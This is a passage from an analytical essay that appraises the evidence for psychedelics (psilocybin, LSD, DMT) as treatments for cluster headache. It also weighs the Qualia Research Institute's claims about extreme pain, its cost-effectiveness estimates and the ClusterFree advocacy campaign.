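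It is also unclear whether "eliminated" refers to acute treatment, which stops an attack that is under way, or preventive treatment, which makes attacks rarer. *Use of Prescribed and Non-Prescribed Treatments for Cluster Headache*, a paper on Swedish patients, lists oxygen and triptans for stopping attacks, and verapamil, lithium and galcanezumab for preventing them.

Sewell, Halpern and Pope interviewed 53 patients who had used either drug for *Response of cluster headache to psilocybin and LSD* (2006), and reported acute treatment and prevention separately. For acute treatment, 22 of 26 psilocybin users said that it stopped attacks. For prevention, 25 of 48 psilocybin users and 7 of 8 LSD users said that the drug ended a bout, and most of those who could judge said that it lengthened their remissions. The LSD figure for ending a bout comes from only eight people, so it is weak evidence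 that LSD works better, though later reviews often report the results as 52% for psilocybin and 88% for LSD. All 53 patients had chosen to take the drugs and to talk about them, so their reports may not be representative.

A questionnaire study of 643 Dutch patients was less selective, since it included people whether or not they used drugs. *Classic Psychedelics in Pain Modulation* gives the study's figures as 56–60% for reduced attack frequency with psilocybin and LSD, and 46% for shorter attacks with psilocybin. These are lower than most of the 2006 results, though they still depend on patients' own judgement of what caused the change.

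### The DMT survey

The most striking claims are about DMT as an acute treatment. Some patients told QRI that it took them from the worst pain to almost none within seconds. In 2026 Yale and the patient organisation Clusterbusters presented interim results from an international online survey of people who use DMT. *DMT use in Cluster Headache*, by Schindler, Lenaburg and Wold, reports 248 completed questionnaires, but only 100 of the respondents met the diagnostic criteria for cluster headache. The 2019 survey didn't check whether its respondents met such criteria. If a similar proportion did not, many of its answers came from people who had another kind of headache, or at least no clear case of cluster headache.

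Eighty-five of the 100 had used DMT to stop attacks. Of these, 67.5% said it completely eliminated the pain. (A few must have skipped the question, since 67.5% of 85 is not a whole number.) About 46% said it worked every time, and another 36% said almost every time. More than half said it worked in under 30 seconds.

Coincidence can't easily explain relief that comes within half a minute on most occasions. An untreated attack lasts at least 15 minutes, so it has at most about a 3% chance of ending by itself in any particular 30 seconds. Spontaneous remission is, however, a serious problem for claims about prevention.

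Self-selection is a larger problem. People who tried DMT once and got no relief are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about it. If people who got complete relief were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true rate would be about 41%, not 67.5%, though the real ratio is unknown. Every respondent also said that their health had improved or stayed the same, which suggests that some users are missing from the sample.

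The results come from a conference abstract that the journal *Neurology* printed without reviewing it. Schindler disclosed having intellectual property related to health care, and Lenaburg disclosed owning stock in Lobe Sciences and having been a paid policy director of Clusterbusters.

No one seems to have published a controlled trial of DMT for cluster headache, and Schindler and colleagues mention one only as something to consider. A commenter on *The best treatment for the most painful medical condition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that if DMT reliably stopped attacks within seconds, a trial could easily show it, whereas the existing results showed only a small drop in attack frequency. The point about a trial is fair, because patients have many attacks, so researchers could compare DMT with a placebo in the same person and would need only a stopwatch and a pain rating.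 But the existing trials tested psilocybin for prevention, so they are weak evidence either way about DMT as an acute treatment.

Doctors may also object on practical grounds. Brain & Life's *Can psychedelics treat neurologic conditions* says psychedelics might stop a single attack but are impractical for people who have several a day. This would be a strong objection to any drug that impairs people for hours, but it is less clear how far it applies to DMT at the low doses some patients describe.

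### Psilocybin trials

The strongest clinical evidence is a randomised, placebo-controlled trial reported in *Exploratory investigation of a patient-informed low-dose psilocybin pulse regimen* (Schindler, Sewell and colleagues, 2022). It tested whether psilocybin made attacks less frequent in the three weeks after treatment began. The researchers pre-screened 238 people, randomised 16 and analysed 14, eight on psilocybin and six on placebo. Attacks fell by 3.2 a week from a baseline of 9.6 in the psilocybin group, and did not change in the placebo group. If the drug did nothing, a difference at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time (p = 0.251). Schindler and colleagues describe the result as negative and attribute this partly to the small sample.

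Three of the eight people on psilocybin and two of the six on placebo had at least 50% fewer attacks. Nobody in either group was free of attacks for the whole three weeks. By contrast, 24% of users in the 2019 survey reported complete elimination of their attacks, although patients at home can adjust their treatment and the trial participants could not.

Both placebo patients who improved this much were among the three in the placebo group with episodic cluster headache, and their bouts were probably ending anyway. The difference between psilocybin and placebo was larger among chronic patients, who seldom have long remissions, but that comparison included only five people on psilocybin and three on placebo.

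Many participants could probably guess what they had taken. On a questionnaire about psychedelic effects, the psilocybin group averaged 21% of the maximum score and the placebo group 1%. The researchers did not formally assess whether the blinding had worked or what participants expected. None was fully satisfied with their existing treatment, so they may well have had high hopes for the trial.

Ten participants returned for a second round at least six months later, and this time all received psilocybin. Schindler, Sewell and colleagues (2024) report in *Psilocybin pulse regimen reduces cluster headache attack frequency* that attacks fell from 18.4 to 9.8 a week, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.013). The number of days on which participants needed acute medication also fell, from 6.3 to 4.0 a week.

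This improvement was much larger than in the first round, but it began from a higher attack rate. The same ten people had averaged 9.6 attacks a week before the first round, so the second treatment brought them back to roughly where they had been then. People may have come back because their headaches had become unusually bad, in which case many would have improved without the drug. The three who had responded poorly to psilocybin in the first round improved by about 50% in the second, as did the two who had responded well. Schindler and colleagues suggest that earlier results may not predict later ones. Natural recovery would produce the same pattern, and without a placebo group it can't be distinguished from an effect of the drug. The fall among the six chronic patients, from 23.1 attacks a week to 10.9 over eight weeks, is harder to explain by natural recovery, but it was not statistically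 significant on its own.

In the headache diaries from the first round, participants rated their attacks before treatment at an average of 5.8 out of 10, where 5 meant moderate and 9 severe. Some had probably taken acute medication, which could have lowered their ratings, and if the scale is compressed, small differences near the top could represent large differences in pain. But if patients' multiplier for the KIP scale is right, a 10 is about six times as intense as a 6. Counting every attack as an instance of the worst pain known to medicine would then considerably overstate the total, which matters for QRI's wider argument.

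A Danish team gave psilocybin to ten people with chronic cluster headache, again as a preventive treatment. According to *A narrative exploration of psilocybin's potential in mental health*, attacks fell by an average of 30%, and one patient had no attacks for 21 weeks. The trial was open-label, and all ten patients knew they were receiving psilocybin, although Paquette, Tolliday and colleagues (2026) call it a randomised controlled trial in *Psychedelics in Cluster Headaches Break the Pain Cycle*.

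### LSD and the trials still under way

*Clinical treatment of cluster headache with the serotonergic indoleamine psychedelics* (Leighton, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes nine patients for whom conventional treatments had failed. A clinic treated them with psilocybin or LSD under compassionate-use rules, which let doctors give unapproved drugs to patients with no good alternatives. Most also received ketamine at other times. Eight of the nine responded to psilocybin or LSD, and Paquette and colleagues report that attacks stopped in six. These results are more encouraging than those of an online survey because the usual drugs had not helped these patients. However, the series is small, has no comparison group, and mixes chronic and episodic patients.

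Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands is running a larger test of LSD, the *LSD to Improve Cluster Headache Impact Trial*. It started in April 2025 and is due to randomise 65 people with chronic cluster headache to LSD or placebo. The trial measures prevention, so even a clear success would not settle whether any psychedelic can stop an attack once it has started. Restricting the trial to chronic patients reduces the problem of bouts ending by themselves. Jansen, Fronczek and colleagues (2024) note in the trial's protocol, *Efficacy and safety of minidosing lysergic acid diethylamide (LSD)*, that most of the existing evidence on LSD comes from case reports and uncontrolled surveys.

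Progress elsewhere has been slow. University Hospital Basel began a placebo-controlled trial, *Lysergic Acid Diethylamide (LSD) as Treatment for Cluster Headache*, in January 2019, with a target of only 30 participants. Its registry entry still listed it as recruiting in February 2025. Paquette and colleagues counted two LSD trials under way in July 2026. Neither appears to have published results as of early December.

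### Known harms

In the 2022 trial, five of the eight people on psilocybin felt nauseous during a session, compared with none on placebo. Three felt anxious. One became paranoid in the second session and skipped the third, but that person's bout ended quickly and they said they would choose the treatment again. Psilocybin also raised blood pressure temporarily. Schindler and colleagues recorded no serious adverse events and found no lasting changes six months later. The second round and the Danish study had no serious events either.

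Across these studies, about 23 people received psilocybin. None had a serious adverse event, but the true rate could still be as high as one in eight, so the studies are too small to rule out harms that would matter a great deal if thousands of patients used the drug. Psilocybin can also cause headaches. *Classic Psychedelics in Pain Modulation* describes an experiment with 18 healthy volunteers in which higher doses caused more severe and longer headaches, though none was worse than moderate and all went away within a day.

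Psychiatric research on psychedelics involves far more people, but its safety record is hard to apply to cluster headache patients. *Psilocybin and Chronic Pain* cites a meta-analysis in which serious adverse events were rare among people who received psilocybin with psychotherapy, and so had professional support. Metaxas (2026) warns in *Caution before canonisation* that psychiatric trials follow participants for only short periods and report harms inconsistently. On 5 December, Stone (2026) reported in *They tried psychedelic treatment for mental illness. They had lingering side effects* that some advocates and researchers want more attention for people who have lasting problems after taking these drugs.

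Patients who treat themselves with psilocybin or related drugs may do so every few weeks or only once or twice a year, and repeated use may carry its own risks. Methysergide, a drug derived from LSD, worked well against cluster headache, but manufacturers withdrew it because it caused a build-up of fibrous tissue. Psilocybin binds less strongly to the receptor responsible, so the risk is probably lower, but no trial has followed these patients for long. The Dutch LSD trial excludes people who have a history of heart-valve disease or who score high on a test of susceptibility to psychosis, according to its listing on Decentrialz.

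Such precautions make trials safer but also limit what doctors can learn from them. The study advertised by Leeds Teaching Hospitals excludes people who have attempted suicide or taken antidepressants in the previous six weeks, and participants can't use sumatriptan, a standard acute treatment, close to the test days. Yet according to Paquette and colleagues, 47–55% of people with cluster headache report suicidal thoughts, and people with the condition are more than five times as likely as others to be depressed. Trials may therefore provide the least information about the risks for patients who have the strongest reasons to try a psychedelic at home.

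## From the intensity of pain to priorities and a campaign

QRI aims its practical advice mainly at effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good. QRI argues that if the intensity of pain is heavy-tailed, a small share of experiences contains most of the world's suffering. It says standard health measures don't capture this, so charities overlook the conditions where they could do the most good. In 2019 Gómez-Emilsson's list of such conditions included cluster headache, migraine, kidney stones, childbirth and fibromyalgia.

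The complaint about health measures is partly justified. The Global Burden of Disease study, which ranks the world's health problems, uses a counterpart of the QALY called the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), with each condition weighted from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Migraine has a weight of 0.44, and cluster headache is not listed separately. *Most painful condition known to mankind* reports that Mario Peres, president-elect of the International Headache Society, has proposed a weight of 0.70 for cluster headache. The highest weight for any condition is 0.79. Under his proposal, an hour of cluster headache would count 1.6 times as much as an hour of migraine, but QRI believes the real ratio is far larger.

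A scale from 0 to 1 could express a hundredfold difference, but only if migraine had a weight of 0.01 or less. A year of constant migraine would then be about as bad as losing four days of life, which few people with migraine would accept. It would be better to let some states count as worse than death, as some QALY estimates already do.

Gómez-Emilsson proposed a different measure, the Hell-Index. A country's score would be the number of seconds per year its people spend in pain above 20 on the McGill Pain Index, which scores the words patients choose to describe their pain. The Hell-Index avoids the dispute about multipliers because it needs only a threshold. But it doesn't count pain just below the threshold, and it treats a second just above it the same as a second of the worst pain possible, which fits poorly with a theory in which the differences at the top are the largest.

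He also argues that non-utilitarians should change their priorities. Almost every ethical view gives some weight to suffering, so discovering that the worst suffering is many times worse than people thought should matter to all of them. He compares this to GDP. Hardly anyone wants to maximise GDP for its own sake, but nobody would ignore a policy that was going to cut it by 99.9%. Extreme pain also destroys people's capacity to live well in other ways. One patient told QRI that the worst attacks felt like a "spiritual violation" from which a person may never recover.

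This argument is persuasive up to a point, but it depends little on the multiplier. If there is a duty to rescue people from torture-like pain, it holds whether the pain is ten or a thousand times worse than a headache. The multiplier matters most to people who add up suffering across a population, and they also need to know how common extreme pain is.

### How common extreme pain is

An anonymous commenter on the 2019 post pointed out that its argument covered only intensity. The commenter estimated having about 8,000 seconds of mild discomfort a day and perhaps one hour of extreme pain in a lifetime, or about 0.12 seconds a day over 80 years. Even a very large difference in intensity might not outweigh such a difference in duration.

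In 2019, QRI assumed that 53 people in 100,000 have cluster headache in a given year, with an average of 30 one-hour attacks each. That is about 0.16 seconds of cluster headache per person per day across the whole population. If the commenter's 8,000 seconds of mild discomfort a day are typical, cluster headache would have to be about 50,000 times as intense to equal the discomfort in total. If extreme pain were a hundred times as intense as mild discomfort, about 7 million people would have to be in extreme pain at any given moment to equal it, and on these figures cluster headache accounts for 14,000 of them.

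The result is very different for individual patients. Someone with 730 one-hour attacks a year spends an average of 7,200 seconds a day in pain, nearly as long as the commenter spends in mild discomfort. With almost any multiplier, cluster headache dominates that person's life. The case for helping such patients is therefore much stronger than the claim that their pain makes up a large part of all human suffering.

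Gómez-Emilsson replied that extreme pain is far more common than people believe. According to figures he cited, 20% of Americans have chronic pain, and for 8% it interferes with most of their lives. But a steady pain of 5 out of 10 could interfere that much, so these figures don't show how many people are in extreme pain. Data on terminal illness may be better evidence. The Lancet Commission on palliative care estimated that more than 25 million people who died in 2015 had serious health-related suffering, though this category also includes more than extreme pain.

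He also gave a mathematical reply. If pain is lognormal within each life, and people's typical levels of pain are lognormal too, then pain across the population is lognormal with an even heavier tail. Someone with a fairly comfortable life would therefore underestimate how much extreme pain there is, just as someone whose friends have ordinary incomes might underestimate the wealth of billionaires.

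The mathematics is correct, but whether the extremes of a lognormal distribution dominate depends on its log standard deviation, as the table shows.

| Log standard deviation of pain | Share of all pain in the worst 1% of moments |
|---|---|
| 1 (the setting in QRI's 2023 simulations) | 9% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 (the setting in QRI's 2019 simulation) | over 99% |

If the log standard deviation is 1 both within lives and between them, the worst 1% of moments contain about 18% of all pain, which is less than "the bulk of suffering" that the 2019 post claimed. The commenter eventually accepted that a few patients have a large share of all cluster headaches, but still found little support for the claim about extreme pain in general.

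The same commenter raised an objection from learning theory. In standard models, pain teaches animals what to avoid. If most suffering came from extreme pain, animals should spend most of their effort avoiding it, but they mostly look for food because they are slightly hungry or it tastes good. Another reader answered that an animal may have to experience extreme pain before it becomes preoccupied with avoiding it, so extreme pain that is rare would not change most animals' behaviour.

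Gómez-Emilsson answered that pain's power to change behaviour reaches a maximum. He said cluster headaches would disrupt a patient's behaviour just as much if they were 10 or even 100 times less painful. This could be true, but it would be a problem for QRI, because pacing, screaming and head-banging could then show that a pain had reached the level where behaviour stops changing, but not how far above that level it was. A simpler answer is that animals can only work to avoid what they can control, and a cluster headache patient can do little to prevent the next attack.

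### The cost of reaching patients

In QRI's 2019 post on DMT, Quintin Frerichs estimated the cost-effectiveness of an online advertising campaign to tell American patients about tryptamines. He calculated that about 37,740 Facebook users in the United States had chronic cluster headache. At $1.72 a click, with one click in ten coming from a sufferer, reaching all of them would cost about $650,000. He assumed that 30% would try the treatment and that it would work for 68% of those who did, the figure from the 2019 patient survey. His estimate came to $87.70 per QALY.

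Frerichs assumed that one in ten people who clicked would have cluster headache of any kind, but then mistakenly counted all of these as chronic patients. By his own figures only 15% would be chronic, so reaching each chronic patient costs nearly seven times as much as he calculated.

| Assumptions | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|
| As published | $87.70 |
| 15% of the sufferers who click are chronic | about $580 |
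| The same, but 1% of them try the treatment instead of 30% | about $17,500 |

Even 15% may be too high. *Chronic Cluster Headache Is a Rare Disease* puts the chronic share at 3.5–13.7%. With that range, the middle figure would be between about $640 and $2,500.

The 1% comes from a commenter who said that commercial websites often turn only about 1% of clicks into purchases. That rate is probably too low for sufferers alone, since many visitors to a shop have no use for the product. Frerichs's assumptions imply that 3% of everyone who clicks would try the treatment. Reducing that to 1% triples the cost, to about $1,750.

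The estimate of the benefits also has problems. Frerichs credited each successful treatment with 0.96 QALYs a year. He valued a treated year at 0.76, and assumed that an untreated patient spends 0.47 of the year in attacks, at a value of −0.429. But he valued the rest of the untreated year at zero, as if the patient were dead between attacks. Valuing that time at 0.76 as well reduces the gain to about 0.56. Also, 0.47 of a year is about 4,100 hours, whereas untreated chronic patients averaged 596 hours in QRI's later simulations.

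Other omissions could make the estimated cost too high. The estimate counts only one year of benefit, although relief might last longer, and leaves out the episodic patients who would also see the advertisements. With so many uncertain factors, the true cost could be many times higher or lower than any figure in the table.

Commenters warned QRI about publishing such numbers. One said that estimates like this have a reputation for amazing results and for being very wrong, and that an overconfident one could hurt QRI more than a good result could help it. The commenter also recommended aiming to reach 30–60% of sufferers, because the last few would be much more expensive to reach. Frerichs himself distrusted QALYs as a measure of such pain, but changing the measure would not correct errors in the number of people reached.

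### Counting days of extreme suffering

Alfredo Parra, who now leads ClusterFree, published a more careful estimate in 2024 in the Qualia Research Institute's *Quantifying the Global Burden of Extreme Pain from Cluster Headaches*. It combines data from a couple of dozen papers on how many people have the disorder and how frequent, long and painful their attacks are. Parra simulated 3,036 patients, grouped by whether their headaches were chronic or episodic and whether they had access to treatment, and scaled the results up to about 3 million adults worldwide.

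In the simulation, patients spent a total of about 74,200 person-years in attacks each year, so about 74,200 people are having an attack at any given moment. Of this total, 46,200 person-years were spent in pain rated 7 out of 10 or above, and 13,600 in pain rated 9 or above. Parra converted the last figure into about 5 million "Days Lived with Extreme Suffering", a measure devised by Jonathan Leighton of the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS). Each day represents 24 hours of extreme pain, which can be added up across patients.

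Less than a fifth of the time in attacks was therefore extreme by this definition. Patients give much higher ratings when asked to look back. In an international survey by Burish and colleagues (2021), 1,604 patients rated cluster headache at 9.7 on average, but in a study where patients recorded 500 attacks in diaries, the median was only about 7. Parra estimated the intensity of untreated attacks, the most important number in the model, from only 119 recorded attacks in two smaller studies, and patients had chosen 42 of those attacks as "typical".

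Parra later reduced the estimate to about 3.1 million days, mainly by changing the share of attacks that are severe. Varying the main assumptions gave a range from 700,000 to 11 million days. Even the lowest figure is a great deal of agony. But 3.1 million days is only about 0.13 seconds per adult per day, so the commenter's objection about frequency still largely applies to the new estimate.

A comparison with migraine shows the same difficulty. Migraine affects about 1.16 billion people a year, several hundred times as many as cluster headache. Using an illustrative distribution of migraine pain, Parra calculated that for cluster headache to cause more pain in total, each point on the 0–10 scale would have to be about six times as bad as the one below. A 10 would then be about 10 million times as bad as a 1.

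The post's introduction gives a much smaller requirement, a difference of four orders of magnitude (ten thousandfold). But that is roughly the range of the gentler curve that Parra tried first, which the post reports was not steep enough. A footnote gives the correct requirement of seven to eight orders of magnitude. It also says that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's central estimate may be about four, with an uncertainty range of two to eight. On that estimate, migraine still causes more total suffering than cluster headache.

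Ignoring all pain below 7 reverses the result, even if each point on the scale is less than twice as bad as the one below it. Ethical views that give absolute priority to the worst suffering would support ignoring the milder pain. Parra also argues that a scale that stops at 10 hides differences between the worst attacks. That could strengthen the case for cluster headache, but nobody has measured by how much.

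Parra, Percy and Gómez-Emilsson extend the argument to research funding in *The Heavy Tail of Extreme Pain Exacerbates Health Inequality: Evidence from Cluster Headache Underinvestment*. ClusterFree says on its home page, *The most painful condition known to medicine demands urgent action*, that the journal *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* has accepted the paper. In its launch announcement, the campaign also complains that cluster headache affects about as many people as multiple sclerosis but receives minuscule investment.

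Cluster headache and multiple sclerosis affect similar numbers of people, but the difference in funding isn't necessarily unfair, because multiple sclerosis can cause permanent disability and the prospects for useful research may differ. Cluster headache's absence from the Global Burden of Disease study is a simpler problem, and Peres's proposal would correct it without requiring anyone to accept QRI's theory of pain.

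### From Clusterbusters to ClusterFree

Patients were campaigning long before QRI took an interest. Bob Wold, who had tried more than 75 prescription drugs for his own headaches, founded Clusterbusters in 2002 to try to get psychedelics approved as prescription medicines. OPIS joined the effort in 2020 with a policy paper calling for legal access to psilocybin. According to QRI's page on the global burden of cluster headache, Canada approved its first psilocybin treatment for the condition in June 2024.

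QRI's campaign began on 24 November 2025 with ClusterFree's *Today we’re announcing a new cluster headache advocacy and research initiative* (2025). Gómez-Emilsson is a co-founder of ClusterFree, and Wold and Leighton are advisers. ClusterFree started with one global open letter and 11 letters to particular countries. It planned to work closely with Clusterbusters and to take the campaign beyond the United States and Britain, where the older group had done most of its work.

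In December ClusterFree (2025) reported that 663 people from 45 countries had signed the global letter, which demands that governments let patients treat their pain legally with psychedelics. The signatories included 175 patients and 80 researchers and advocates. The philosopher Peter Singer signed early and wrote a column on the subject that month. ClusterFree hoped for 2,000 signatures and at least $50,000 in donations by the end of the year. It had received seed money from a private donor, and QRI was its fiscal sponsor while ClusterFree considered setting up a British charity.

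The campaign also calls for better access to standard treatments, and its case is strongest here. High-flow oxygen is legal, and medical guidelines recommend it. In the international patient survey, 54% of those who used oxygen called it very or completely effective. But according to ClusterFree's announcement, only 47% of patients in the European Union had unrestricted access to standard treatments in 2019. Improving access would not require changing drug laws or running new trials.

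### Whether patients should wait for trials

Critics have objected since 2019 that QRI's claims about psychedelics go beyond the evidence. Gómez-Emilsson wrote that millions of people could be "nearly-instantly cured". A reader who had reviewed the literature called this hyperbole and said the evidence was only suggestive. Gómez-Emilsson stood by the claim, saying that even if the drugs worked for only 20% of sufferers, that would still be millions. By QRI's figures at the time, 20% would be about 800,000 to 1.5 million people.

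Some of the campaign's later material has the same fault. One fundraising appeal says that 70,000 people are "in extreme agony right now", which is close to Parra's figure for everyone having an attack of any severity. His figure for pain at 9 or above was 13,600, and the revised one is about 8,600. *Near instantly aborting the worst pain imaginable*, a post promoting ClusterFree, states as fact that DMT stops attacks almost at once, although the evidence is patients' own reports. ClusterFree is more careful about psychedelics in general on its home page, where it attributes its figure of 70–80% relief to "surveyed users".

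In 2024 another critic urged Parra to wait for a properly powered randomised trial before concluding that psychedelics were so effective. Leighton replied that the evidence was overwhelming when taken together. Many patients report that psychedelics work, including some whose chronic headaches ended after treatment, but they generally report that other drugs, such as cannabis, do not. He added that people in such extreme pain have a right to psychedelics even if some doubt remains.

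Leighton's comparison with cannabis is useful because hope alone should make patients report relief from any drug they try, but the comparison can't remove the self-selection in these reports. Patients in such severe pain should need less evidence before trying a drug, since even a modest chance of relief may be worth the risk, but the severity of their pain doesn't make the drug more likely to work. This argument supports compassionate access under medical supervision and an end to prosecuting patients who treat themselves, but not telling patients that a cure already exists.

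The two sides agree more about research than this dispute suggests. Parra has called a large trial of DMT a great use of money, and in 2024 was seeking donors for Schindler's planned survey of DMT users. Leighton thinks a trial comparing DMT with sumatriptan would have to follow patients for months, because many believe that sumatriptan causes further attacks and loses its effect. He says large trials are lacking because it is hard to recruit enough patients and to fund studies of drugs that companies can't directly patent. Recruitment may be the easier problem to solve. In *Patient perspectives on research gaps in cluster headache* (2026), 62% of 202 participants were interested in joining a trial, and psilocybin attracted the largest share who were "very interested", at 66%.
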